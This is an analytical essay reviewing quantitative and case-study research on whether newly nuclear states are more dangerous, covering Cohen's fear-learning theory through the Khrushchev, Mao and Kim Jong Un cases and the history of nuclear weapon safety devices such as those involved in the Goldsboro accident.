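Two other articles in the same 2009 issue of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* examined whether acquiring nuclear weapons has any effect that could fade with age, and their findings differed. According to Sanaei's review, *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes* (Gartzke and Jo 2009) found that possession has no appreciable effect on how often crises occur. It did find that other countries are more likely to grant diplomatic recognition to nuclear-capable states. When Fox and colleagues reran the data and code in 2020, they got the same coefficient for recognition, 0.168, which is about five times its standard error. The rerun did not cover the results on disputes.

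*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) reported much larger effects. It found that disputes and war were both more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war dropped steeply, though they took more risks in minor disputes. If these results are right, a rivalry is most dangerous while only one state has the bomb. A new nuclear state's early years could then be more dangerous than its later ones even without any learning, because the danger would end when its rival also got the bomb.

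Bell and Miller then reworked the analysis. They note that earlier work implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs of states. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, they explain that a computational error had inflated the estimate by a factor of several million (Bell and Miller 2013).

The estimate that pairs of nuclear states go to war millions of times less often than other pairs should have looked suspicious, because the record is so small. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, count 1,115 pair-years between 1954 and 2010 in which both states had nuclear weapons. If something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, by the usual 95 percent standard. Even a record with no wars would therefore be compatible with roughly one war every 370 pair-years. Establishing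 a rate millions of times lower than that of other pairs would take millions of pair-years. The record also includes a war, since the Kargil War reached the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths.

Bell and Miller also accounted for how much each pair had fought before it had nuclear weapons. If two rivals have a dispute in half of all years, both before and after they build the bomb, and an average pair has one in a hundred years, a researcher who compares the rivals with the average pair will conclude that nuclear weapons multiply disputes by fifty. Comparing the rivals with their own past would show no effect. After accounting for this history, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor more or less likely to have minor conflicts. This result does not prove that nuclear weapons have no effect on war, and Bell and Miller allow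 that they may still deter certain kinds, such as wars of conquest.

Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict when only one side had the bomb, and the extra conflict seemed to be mostly with states the nuclear state had not fought before. They suggest that a nuclear Iran might therefore quarrel with new adversaries in the Gulf more than with old enemies such as Saudi Arabia.

*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (Suh 2023) challenges that finding too. It reanalysed Bell and Miller's data and found that the emboldening effect depended on including every pair of states in the world and pooling them all in one regression. Pooling can make a lasting difference between pairs look like an effect of the bomb. When Suh handled those differences in other ways, the emboldening effect was no longer robust, but a deterrent effect was. Other states were less likely to start disputes with nuclear-armed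 ones, which fits the drop in attacks after acquisition that Sobek and colleagues found. *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons* (Suh 2022), a shorter account for general readers, suggests that a nuclear threat is more believable from a state defending its own territory than from one trying to take someone else's.

Bailo and Goldsmith make a similar complaint about including every pair. Their conflict scores, in which 0 means no dispute, show how different the groups are.

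| Pairs, 1954–2010 | Number of pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state nuclear | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One state nuclear | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both states nuclear | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

The raw average dispute rate is 25 times as high for pairs of nuclear states as for pairs without nuclear weapons. But most of the pairs without nuclear weapons are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about. A pooled analysis gives Botswana and Costa Rica as much weight as India and Pakistan, and Bailo and Goldsmith ask whether anyone should predict how Botswana would behave toward Costa Rica if both had nuclear weapons.

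The bottom row is hardly more uniform, since 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict at all. India and Pakistan make up only 21 of the 1,115 pair-years, but the published averages imply that they account for about a quarter of the total conflict score. The five pairs with the most conflict account for about 85 percent of it, so any conclusion about nuclear pairs in general is based mostly on those five.

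Bailo and Goldsmith examined three pairs of states separately instead of pooling cases: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each, they built an artificial comparison by blending other pairs of states so that the blend's level of conflict tracked that of the real pair before it had nuclear weapons. The blend's later level of conflict served as an estimate of what would have happened without nuclear weapons. Conventional conflict rose above that estimate, as the stability-instability paradox predicts, in only one of the three pairs. The method makes a fairer comparison, but three pairs are too few to support a general rule. Bailo and Goldsmith also leave for future research whether nuclear pairs eventually settle down, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during détente.

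### Whether the age effect survives

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Horowitz's result on years of possession. Bell and Miller, and separately Suh, retested whether having the weapons matters, not how long a state has had them. Their disagreement is still relevant because Horowitz also used disputes between states that differ in many ways besides their weapons. His result might disappear under the same scrutiny. It might also survive even if possession has no effect on average, since boldness in the early years and caution later could cancel out.

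Sagerstrom came fairly close to a test of timing. The thesis predicts that an established nuclear state will grow more hostile toward a new one until the new state's first nuclear test, and less hostile afterwards. The regressions gave little support to this prediction. The case studies gave more, especially the one on American policy toward China, but Sagerstrom both proposed the theory and interpreted the cases.

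Sanaei's results fit poorly with Horowitz's. He scored each nuclear state from 0 to 5 on the risk that someone might use its weapons without authority, adding points for factors such as unstable relations between the army and the government or poor warning systems. In his example for 2000, Pakistan scores 5, India 2 and no other state more than 1. States with higher scores were less likely to be the targets of disputes, but also less likely to respond when challenged. He thinks their leaders feared what might happen to their own weapons in the confusion of a fight.

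New nuclear states tend to have weak controls over their weapons, so on Sanaei's account they should respond to fewer challenges, but Horowitz found that they respond to more. Both could be right if inexperience makes a state bolder and poor control makes it more cautious. However, Sanaei did not test the effect of years of possession, and he concedes that his index is somewhat arbitrary. If he is right, some new nuclear states are cautious from the start, before any learning, and better control of their weapons might make them bolder.

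In the newest work, Atwell and Logan argue that earlier results conflicted because researchers overlooked indirect conflict, such as fighting through proxies. This omission could easily create a false impression of learning. A government that sends its own soldiers across a border in its first nuclear decade and arms rebels in its second would appear in fewer disputes in the usual data, even if it still wanted the same province.

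### Age and the calendar

A state's nuclear age is the number of years since it became a nuclear state, so it rises with each calendar year. If the world becomes calmer for reasons unrelated to nuclear experience, every existing nuclear state will seem to have become more cautious as it aged.

The figures below are invented. Three states each face ten challenges per decade, and how often they respond to a challenge depends only on the decade. The states learn nothing, but relations among the great powers improve.

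| Invented state | Challenges answered in the 1950s | 1960s | 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, nuclear from 1950 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| B, nuclear from 1950 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| C, nuclear from 1960 | Not yet nuclear | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

In their first nuclear decades, the three states answered 16 of 30 challenges, or 53 percent. In later decades they answered 14 of 50, or 28 percent. A researcher who looked only at age would wrongly attribute this drop to experience. The 1960s column shows that C, then a beginner, behaved exactly like A and B.

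Sanaei recognized that states' different starting dates could bias results in this way, and he included a variable that separates disputes before and after the end of the Cold War, divided at 1988. This helps account for a sudden change around that year. It wouldn't help with the invented states, whose three decades all fall before 1988, and it wouldn't account for a thaw within the Cold War, such as the one after the Cuban missile crisis.

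A stricter approach is to give every state and every year its own adjustment in the model. If the data contain only nuclear states, however, a steady effect of nuclear age becomes impossible to estimate, no matter how many disputes the researcher has. The state's adjustment absorbs the year it acquired the bomb, the year's adjustment absorbs the current date, and the difference between the two is the state's nuclear age. Adding states that never built the bomb makes the effect possible to estimate, since they live through the same years without ageing as nuclear powers. But the researcher then has to assume that a thaw in the Cold War calmed Sweden and the Soviet Union equally, which is hard to believe because the Soviet Union was one of the two sides.

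The best evidence would come from states that acquired nuclear weapons late, because five of the ten nuclear states had tested by 1964 and spent their first decade with the weapons in the Cold War. If newness is dangerous in itself, later arrivals should have been dangerous in calmer times too. Pakistan fits, since it fought the Kargil War after the Cold War. But it had already fought India three times before either country tested a weapon, so the rivalry may explain more than the newness of the bomb does. North Korea also looks dangerous, but Suh points out that it was already staging provocations around American elections before it had nuclear weapons.

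### Ten states and their starting dates

Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so even a dataset with a million entries can give a false sense of precision. If each state were equally likely to become calmer or rougher after its first decade, at least eight of the ten would become calmer by chance about 5.5 percent of the time, which just misses the conventional 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. In practice the evidence would be weaker still, because the ten states shared the same wars, alliances and thaws and were therefore not independent cases.

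The choice of starting date affects how we interpret the Cuban missile crisis as well as Kargil. *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (Cohen 2015), which argues that experience moderates new nuclear states, dates the Soviet Union's capability from 1959, when its missiles could reliably reach the United States, and Pakistan's from about 1990. Using the 1959 date, the missile crisis came within four years of the Soviet Union becoming a nuclear state, so the most dangerous moment of the Cold War supports the learning hypothesis. Counting from the first Soviet test, it came after thirteen years, when the Soviet Union was no longer a new nuclear state.

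Cohen has a sensible reason for his Soviet date, since weapons that can't reach an enemy may not embolden anyone. France's starting date is also a matter of choice, because France tested a weapon in 1960 but Kroenig and Trager record no French stockpile until 1964. A researcher who already knows when the crises happened may find good reasons for starting dates just before them. Setting one rule for every state in advance would guard against this, though it would fit some states badly.

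### What the average hides

Arsenals tend to grow as nuclear states age, so even a perfectly measured effect of age could be due to the arsenal. Kroenig and Trager compared pairs of nuclear states in which one side could not reliably deliver its weapons to the other's homeland with pairs in which both could. In a 2015 draft, they estimated that a dispute is about ten and a half times as likely when both sides can reach each other's homeland. The estimate rests on only 46 disputes between 1950 and 1992. If it is even roughly right, growing arsenals would make older nuclear pairs more prone to disputes, which could hide the effect of learning in the average. Against an opponent without nuclear weapons, a larger arsenal might instead frighten the opponent into leaving challenges unanswered, which would resemble part of what Horowitz found.

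Cohen doubts that military power explains the later calm. He writes that the military balance hardly changed when the Soviet Union, China and Pakistan stopped their challenges, and that no defences could have prevented them from trying again. He bases his argument on particular cases rather than the statistics, so it depends on his reading of those cases.

Settled borders also make it hard to measure the effect of learning. If two states agree on a frontier, their disputes may stop because they have nothing left to fight over. Comparing only pairs whose borders remain in dispute would remove this effect, but it could also remove some of the effect of learning, because a frightened government may have settled the border after learning how dangerous the quarrel was.

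The average also hides how quickly each state changes, which matters for judging whether caution requires a crisis. On Cohen's dates, the Soviet Union changed course after almost four years, China after five and Pakistan after twelve, each following a crisis. Suppose that each was bold until its crisis and careful from then on. The number of bold states would fall from three to two after the fourth year, to one after the fifth and to none after the twelfth. The average would then show caution developing over a dozen years, although no state had changed gradually. A better test would line states up by the date of their first serious crisis instead of their first weapon, and compare them with states that had held weapons for years without such a crisis. With only ten nuclear states in all, both groups would be very small.

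## How fear of imminent nuclear war changes leaders

Few leaders have lived through a nuclear crisis, so researchers have to study its effects on them case by case. Cohen studied leaders of the Soviet Union, China and Pakistan, and concludes that leaders who want to change the status quo become cautious only after they have personally feared that nuclear war was imminent.

### From an easy threat to a nuclear crisis

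Cohen's book *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017) contains the full theory. Kang, in *When Proliferation Causes Peace*, a review that shares the book's title, calls it the ALF model, for availability, learning and fear. "Availability" refers to the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. The theory runs roughly as follows:

1. A leader with new nuclear weapons wants something that his rival refuses to give up, such as territory.
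2. He makes a nuclear threat and it seems to work. The success comes readily to mind, so he concludes that such threats are safe and useful.
3. He keeps making threats, even after some of them fail, until a rival's response brings on a serious crisis.
4. For some hours or days he expects nuclear war.
5. If he believes that he has some control over whether war comes, he backs away, and afterwards he avoids anything that might lead to another such crisis.

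Schelling called threats like these compellence. Unlike deterrence, compellence aims to make a rival do something, or stop something it has already begun. Cohen (2013), in *North Korea, Nuclear Weapons, and No Good Options*, explains why compellence is usually harder. The side making the demand has to move first, and its rival can defy it by doing nothing. Both sides have also lived with the existing situation for years, so a threat to risk nuclear war over it is hard to believe. He cites Sechser and Fuhrmann's study of threats between 1918 and 2001, in which nuclear compellence succeeded about 20 percent of the time, less often than conventional threats. A leader who expects nuclear threats to compel a rival is therefore usually wrong, but one apparent success may keep him from noticing.

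Cohen expects fear to make leaders accept less risk, but he isn't sure it makes them think nuclear war more probable. The general staff in the earlier example decided against invading because the enemy had dispersed its missiles, which raised the estimated chance of retaliation from 10 to 25 percent, above the staff's limit of 20. A frightened leader might keep the estimate at 10 percent and lower the limit to 5. He would also call off the invasion, but if the missiles later returned to their old bases, the staff would be willing to invade and he would not.

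In Cohen's theory, fear of imminent nuclear war makes a leader more cautious only if he believes he has some control over the outcome. A leader who feels fully in control has little reason to change, and one who feels he has no control gains nothing by holding back. Cohen's example of the latter is Fidel Castro, who ruled Cuba in 1962 but had no authority over the Soviet weapons there. By 27 October Castro expected an American invasion within one to three days. He wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that if the Americans invaded, the Soviet Union should eliminate the danger forever, "however harsh and terrible the solution would be". Others have attributed Castro's attitude to ideology or personality, and a single case can't rule that out. Cohen nevertheless concludes from it that nobody should stage a crisis to teach a new nuclear state caution, because a leader who thinks his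 regime is about to fall may use his weapons.

Cohen doesn't think reading can replace the experience. People avoid situations like those that once frightened them, and reading history doesn't frighten them in the same way. He also cites a finding by the political scientist Robert Jervis that people learn little from the experience of others, even others who have much in common with them and face the same situation. His cases seem to support this. Mao Zedong had more than six years to study the Cuban missile crisis before China's own crisis in 1969, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, had nearly forty before he feared nuclear war in 2002.

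However, Cohen's sample includes only leaders who had crises. A leader who studied Cuba and decided not to make nuclear threats would probably not have had one. His cases therefore show only that reading about Cuba was not enough for some leaders.

### Laboratory fear

The psychology behind the theory comes mainly from Lerner and Keltner. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), they found that fearful people judged risks pessimistically and made cautious choices, while angry people judged risks optimistically and made bolder ones. They found both patterns in people who were already fearful or angry and in people they had made fearful or angry for the study. The effects also depended on how certain and controllable things seemed, and Cohen bases his condition about control on this result.

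A study of Americans' reactions to the September 11 attacks had similar results. According to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003), people who were mainly angry generally rated the risk of further attacks lower than people who were mainly afraid, and they supported tougher policies. This complicates Cohen's theory, because a crisis can humiliate a leader as well as frighten him. If he emerges more angry than afraid, this research suggests he will take more risks.

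The experiments also fit the theory less closely than Cohen implies. In the framework that Lerner and Keltner used, fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and little control. Cohen's theory requires a leader who is terrified but still believes he can influence events, which is possible but a narrower condition than fear alone. Fearful people in the experiments also gave higher estimates of risk, but Cohen is unsure whether fear has this effect on leaders.

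In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (2025), a team of psychologists repeated three of the 2001 experiments with 780 Americans recruited online. The results supported the framework for people's general optimism about risk, but not for every measure. The team also tested hope, which, like fear, involves low certainty and little control. If those two features explain why fear affects judgments of risk, hope should have a similar effect, but the test did not support the framework's assumptions. The title of Chambers (2024), *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, is a fair summary of the study. The replication compared people who differed in how fearful they usually were and did not induce fear, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a single episode of fear, which matters most to Cohen.

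Cohen acknowledges that, for ethical reasons, the fear in these experiments has to wear off within hours, and probably minutes, but he argues that fear of nuclear war should have a much greater effect. He cites research in which strong fear caused lifelong psychological conditions, and other research in which emotions strongly affected financial decisions even though the people making them had good reasons to be rational. His guess is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on heads of government, who decide over days and with advisers, and many of whom rose to power by taking risks. The theory requires fear from a single week of crisis to shape a leader's policy for years, and no laboratory experiment comes close to showing that it can.

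### Khrushchev in Berlin and Cuba

Khrushchev began making nuclear threats before he could carry them out. During the 1956 Suez crisis, he made what Cohen calls a bluff by threatening Britain and France. The two countries soon withdrew from Egypt, mainly because of American financial pressure. Cohen quotes Khrushchev's son Sergei, who thought his father had discovered that just talking about nuclear missiles could achieve a great deal.

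In November 1958 Khrushchev set a deadline for American, British and French troops to leave West Berlin, a Western-held enclave inside communist East Germany. He let it pass in 1959 and renewed the demand in 1961. Cohen counts three such threats, none of which won the concessions Khrushchev wanted. Cohen searched Soviet archival material and the published histories and found no evidence that Khrushchev feared imminent nuclear war before 24 October 1962.

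By that date the Cuban missile crisis had begun, and President Kennedy had announced a naval quarantine of the island on 22 October. Khrushchev told his colleagues during the crisis that they had "started out and then got afraid". A Soviet deputy foreign minister said, in cruder language, that Khrushchev had soiled himself when he heard that the American bomber and missile command had gone to the alert level just below war. On 30 October Khrushchev told Czechoslovakia's president that they had truly been on the verge of war. In December he told the American editor Norman Cousins that of course he had been scared, and was glad of it if his fear had helped prevent a war.

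This is unusually good evidence of what a leader felt, though it has flaws. Cohen's 2013 article dates the remark about getting afraid to 25 October, but his 2015 source note points to a meeting on 22 October, which would be earlier than any fear he had previously found. The December conversation is weaker evidence than the October remarks, because by then Khrushchev had withdrawn the missiles and had good reason to present his retreat as wise.

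Khrushchev's policy changed after the Cuban missile crisis. According to Cohen, he did not try to put missiles back in Cuba, accepted a situation in West Berlin that he had called intolerable, and offered concessions in the stalled talks on a nuclear test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban in 1963 and set up a hotline that same year.

The Berlin Wall could also explain why Khrushchev dropped the Berlin issue after the Cuban crisis. Before August 1961, East Germany was losing much of its skilled workforce through West Berlin. The wall stopped this more than a year before the crisis, so the issue may have become less urgent. Cohen replies that Khrushchev still had aims in Berlin when he sent the missiles to Cuba. If so, the wall had not satisfied him, and something else must explain his later restraint. The answer therefore depends on why he sent the missiles.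 If he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, he may have largely given up on Berlin before the crisis frightened him.

Khrushchev might have changed course because of what he learned about Kennedy, not because he was afraid. In what Kang calls the rational-signaling model, a leader makes threats to show his resolve and stops once his opponent responds in a way that is too costly to be a bluff. According to Kang, this model cannot explain why leaders in Cohen's cases kept making threats after their opponents had sent costly signals.

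The Berlin crisis supports both sides of this argument. In the summer of 1961 Kennedy called up reserves and sent more troops to the city, and in October Khrushchev dropped his deadline. This was more than a year before the first fear of imminent nuclear war that Cohen could find, which fits the signaling model. But Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year, so he had hardly become cautious overall. Kennedy's signal seems to have changed one policy, while the change after October 1962 was much broader. This difference supports Cohen's argument, although the Cuban crisis may simply have been a stronger signal.

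A larger arsenal can't explain Khrushchev's caution, because he became careful while the United States still had far more long-range missiles. The large Soviet build-up came later, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. The build-up doesn't contradict Cohen's theory, which is about threats and not the size of arsenals. But it does suggest that Soviet leaders also learned from Cuba not to enter another crisis from a weaker position, which would be simple learning in Nye's sense.

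Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, so he provides only two years of evidence. For later years, Cohen argues that authoritarian states have small leaderships, so a leader's likely successors may have been afraid in the same crisis. Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev, had belonged to the Soviet leadership in 1962. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Brezhnev warned Washington that the Soviet Union might act alone to enforce a ceasefire. The United States raised the alert level of its forces around the world, including its nuclear forces. Brezhnev did not send troops, and the crisis soon ended. His restraint fits Cohen's theory better than his warning does. The nuclear alert came from the United States, which had possessed nuclear weapons for 28 years and had also been through the Cuban crisis.

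### Mao and the border war of 1969

By February 1969, Soviet troops were patrolling more aggressively around Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River between China and the Soviet Union, and had seriously wounded several Chinese soldiers. In March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet force there. Cohen writes in one passage that the ambush killed 200 Soviet troops and in another that China killed "several". The usual count of Soviet dead for all the fighting there in March is about 60, so 200 is probably much too high.

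A war scare followed. The Chinese government dug tunnels across the country and moved many people out of the cities. In August, Mao said it was unwise for all the central officials to gather in Beijing, because a single atomic bomb could kill many of them. The leaders then left the capital. On 18 October, according to Cohen, China put its missile forces on their highest alert, ready for immediate launch, because it feared that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators might be cover for an attack. Mao's deputy, Lin Biao, demanded reports on the plane every few minutes. The negotiators were lower-ranking officials and did not include the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, as Cohen claims. Kosygin had met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing airport in September.

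If Mao was as frightened as this suggests, his fear created danger before it did any good. Chinese forces stayed on full alert for another six months, and missiles ready for immediate launch make an accidental war more likely. Cohen's theory is about what leaders do after a crisis, so it applies only if they survive what frightened governments do during it.

China did not attack Soviet positions on the island again. Cohen thinks that Mao, like Khrushchev, had learned from his own fear. The case is weaker than Khrushchev's for several reasons:

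- Cohen conceded in 2013 that there was "no direct evidence" that Mao feared imminent nuclear war. Cohen states in 2015 that he did, but mostly infers it from the evacuation and the alerts.
- The last skirmish at Zhenbao came before the war scare, by Cohen's own account. The fighting there had therefore already stopped before most of the dated evidence of fear.
- Mao was answering Soviet patrols, so his earlier conduct was perhaps closer to what Bell calls steadfastness than to aggression.

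It is also unclear whether Mao felt he had any control. Cohen argues that Khrushchev, Mao and Musharraf had supreme power at home and so must have believed they had real influence over whether war came. But in the 2013 article, Cohen defines control as a leader's belief that he can influence whether nuclear war occurs, and explicitly excludes control over his own military or bureaucracy, so Mao's power at home is weak evidence that he felt in control. Mao faced a far stronger enemy and expected a surprise attack, so his position seems closer to Castro's than to Khrushchev's. Yet he became cautious. Either Mao felt more in control than the evacuation suggests, or a sense of control matters less than Cohen thinks.

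China's rapprochement with the United States cannot explain why the border fighting stopped in 1969, because President Nixon's national security adviser did not make his first secret visit to Beijing until July 1971. It may help to explain why the border stayed quiet, since China then had less reason to feel isolated. The rapprochement might itself be a result of fear, if Mao turned to Washington because the Soviet Union had frightened him. The military balance is a stronger alternative explanation for the end of the fighting. Cohen says that Brezhnev could not have prevented further Chinese attacks, but the Soviet Union could punish China for them, and it had seriously considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969. Even a leader who had never been frightened might have decided that an uninhabited island was not worth the risk.

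It is also unclear whether the caution outlasted Mao, who died in 1976. In 1979, under Deng Xiaoping, China invaded Vietnam, which had signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union a few months earlier. China kept the war short and did not attack Soviet territory, but it accepted some risk of a Soviet response.

### When to start the clock

Cohen counts the Soviet Union as a nuclear state from 1959, when it had long-range missiles, but he counts China from its first nuclear test in 1964. He also says China developed nuclear missiles in 1964, but it did not test a missile with a live nuclear warhead until 1966, and in 1969 none of its missiles could reach Moscow. By the standard he applies to the Soviet Union, China would count from 1966 at the earliest. If a state also had to be able to hit its enemy's capital, the crisis of 1969 would have come before China counted as a nuclear state.

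| State | Crisis | Years since first test | Years since Cohen's starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | October 1962 | 13 | Almost 4 |
| China | 1969 | 5 | 5 |
| Pakistan | May 2002 | 4 | 12 |

Each column places two of the three crises within the first decade, but counting from the first test excludes the Soviet Union, while Cohen's dates exclude Pakistan. The Soviet date is also awkward because Khrushchev made his first Berlin demand in November 1958, before the missiles that supposedly emboldened him could reliably reach the United States. He may have been counting on having such missiles soon, or on his opponents believing that he already did.

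This affects the claim that new nuclear states are especially dangerous, but not Cohen's central claim that fear comes before restraint, because that order is the same whatever starting date is used. If fear is what makes leaders careful, a state's nuclear age matters only because an older state is more likely to have leaders who have feared nuclear war. A thirty-year-old nuclear state could be as dangerous as a new one if it had never had a serious crisis, or if everyone who remembered its last one had left office.

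### Kim Jong Un as a test

Cohen built his theory on past crises, so a prediction is a better test of it. He made one about North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, in November 2013, when North Korea could not yet hit the United States with a nuclear missile. Cohen expected that once it could, Kim would make bolder and more frequent threats, leading to a worse crisis than any before it, in which Kim would fear nuclear war or the end of his regime. Cohen thought Kim would then become more moderate if he felt some control, but might use his weapons if he felt none. Kang notes that Cohen returned to North Korea in the last chapter of his 2017 book.

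North Korea reached or came close to this capability in 2017, which *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018) calls a banner year for its nuclear programme. In September President Trump told the United Nations that the United States might have to "totally destroy" North Korea, and Kim answered with a personal statement promising a severe response. In January 2018 the Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, judged the threat of war on the Korean peninsula higher than at any time in recent history. Kim then suspended nuclear and long-range missile tests and met Trump in Singapore in June, so at that point the prediction seemed fairly accurate.

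But Kim's turn to diplomacy would not have been surprising even if he had never been afraid. Cohen himself cites the Korea specialist Victor Cha, who found that for thirty years every North Korean provocation had led within about six months to talks in which North Korea gained something. Kim had also announced in November 2017 that his nuclear force was complete, so he had less need to test and more to bargain with.

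North Korea's moderation didn't last, either. According to the Asia Society, North Korea revealed in 2019 that it would accept only a form of denuclearization that wasn't bound by its past commitments, and Kim signalled that this had to begin with large cuts to the American military presence in the region. In 2022 North Korea resumed testing intercontinental missiles and passed a law that allows it to use nuclear weapons first in some circumstances. These actions don't seem to fit Cohen's theory, in which a frightened leader avoids anything that might bring the danger back.

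The evidence so far does not support the prediction of greater boldness either. In 2010, years before it had such missiles, North Korea sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, and shelled an island, killing four people. From 2017 to the end of 2024, it did nothing comparably deadly to South Korea. Roehrig and Logan (2024) argue that deterrence against North Korea is stronger than some fear, which could explain this even if Kim has not changed. Earlier nuclear states may also be a poor comparison. The Lowy Institute's *Trump, Kim and the North Korean nuclear missile melodrama* points out that no minor power seeking to change the status quo had previously been in such a lopsided nuclear standoff with the United States.

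Cohen could reply that Kim was never truly afraid in 2017, so the theory has yet to be properly tested on him. Or he could say that Kim was afraid but felt he had no control, though then the theory has to explain why Kim turned to diplomacy. Choosing between these replies would require knowing what Kim felt, and a former CIA analyst writes in Brookings' *The Education of Kim Jong-un* that the agency considered North Korea "the hardest of the hard targets". Historians have minutes of meetings and Khrushchev's own admissions to show what he felt, but for Kim they have mostly his behaviour, which can't be both the evidence that he was afraid and the result that his fear is meant to explain.

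## How control over the weapons improved after accidents

A leader who has feared nuclear war can stay out of the next crisis, but the safety of the bombs themselves depends on engineers, guards and aircrews. They can learn from small failures in a way that statesmen can't, because an air force with thousands of bombs will accidentally drop some, burn some and wire some wrongly, usually without a nuclear explosion.

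### Always and never

A nuclear state wants its weapons always to work when its leaders give the order and never to work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem. Specialists call the "always" side positive control and the "never" side negative control. Reliable information about new nuclear states was scarce, so in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, a winter 1992–93 article, Feaver offered a framework for working out how they would organize control of their weapons. According to the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, some states may change their arrangements as a crisis unfolds, which affects the risk of accidental or unauthorized use.

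Making a bomb less likely to detonate by accident usually makes it more likely to fail when needed, and vice versa. Suppose a bomb fires only if every switch in a chain closes. Each switch has a 1 percent chance of closing by mistake in a crash and a 1 percent chance of sticking open when the crew needs it to close.

| Switches in the chain | Chance of firing in a crash | Chance of failing when ordered |
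|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 3.9% |

If the switches fail independently, as assumed in the figures, adding more of them improves safety a lot and reduces reliability only a little. But a crash violent enough to close one switch may close others too.

*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001) describes a conflict between safety and use control over when to ready a weapon. Stevens spent three decades on weapon safety, mostly at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. A safety switch and a lock against unauthorized use both keep a circuit open. The crew should close the safety switch as late as possible, after committing to the target, but the lock should be released as soon as a valid order arrives, or the weapon may not be ready in time. Some F-4 fighters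 assigned to NATO could not signal the safety switch on one type of bomb during flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send the signal when they unlocked the bomb. The air force instead bypassed the switch when loading the bombs, so they stood on peacetime alert without one of their two safety features.

Early American bombs were easier to keep safe because crews stored the nuclear core apart from the explosives. In the late 1950s designers began sealing the core inside, which made the bombs ready for immediate use but removed the simplest safeguard. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes a 1958 briefing at which an officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero". Engineers were less sure. A 1959 Sandia study, apparently by a young physicist named Carl Carlson, called safety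 a matter of "playing percentages" as long as the military wanted its weapons ready, and warned that others might mistake an accident for the start of a war.

### One switch at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. It was on airborne alert, a practice of keeping loaded bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Two hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of about four megatons. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, reconstructs what happened to one of them:

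1. The bomb bay twisted and pulled out an arming pin, which the crew would normally have pulled with a cord from the cockpit.
2. As the bomb fell away, a generator gave it internal power.
3. Pressure switches responded to the fall, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on.
4. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.
5. A switch that the crew controlled from the cockpit was still set to "safe", and it stopped the signal.

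Stevens, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, remarked that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed, and others that all but one switch operated. Both are true, but the switch's record supports the more worried view. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein describes, engineers said that switches of this type had operated by mistake in thirty-odd other incidents. The other bomb fell without a parachute, and according to the National Security Archive, the impact turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts the bomb needed to fire. Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) quotes a later review by Parker Jones of Sandia, who judged that this model "did not possess adequate safety" for airborne alert.

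Sandia had designed a remedy before the crash. Its engineers reviewed the stockpile after an official committee raised concerns in 1957, and by January 1961 a modification kit that removed the cords was on its way to the air force. The crash sped up the repair, because the air force then took bombs of this type off alert and stored them until crews had fitted the kit. Stevens adds that, as far as he knew, nobody had a procedure for checking whether crews made such repairs on time.

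The crash also influenced policy. In January 1963 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, cited it in a meeting where he opposed giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. He worried that an accidental explosion or launch, American or Soviet, might set off a war.

### Locks against people

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a weapon. It holds open a switch in the arming circuit. To close the switch, an officer connects a control box and enters a code, which travels to the lock as electrical pulses. The circuit stays broken until the correct code is entered, whatever else the crew has done. Entering it lets the crew begin the usual steps for arming the weapon, but doesn't fire it.

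A thief who tried a different four-digit code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 combinations in about 28 hours. Later designs therefore lock up after a few wrong attempts. Designers also bury the switch deep in the weapon so that a thief can't easily wire around it.

The coded switch was first designed to prevent accidents. Many warheads had safety switches that closed only when they sensed the motion of flight, but a demolition charge that soldiers carry into place has no such distinctive motion. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, invented a switch that responded to a pattern of pulses instead. In 1960 two of his colleagues described the work to Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. That December, Agnew toured NATO bases with members of Congress who were worried about American custody of the weapons there, and he realized the switch could serve as a lock.

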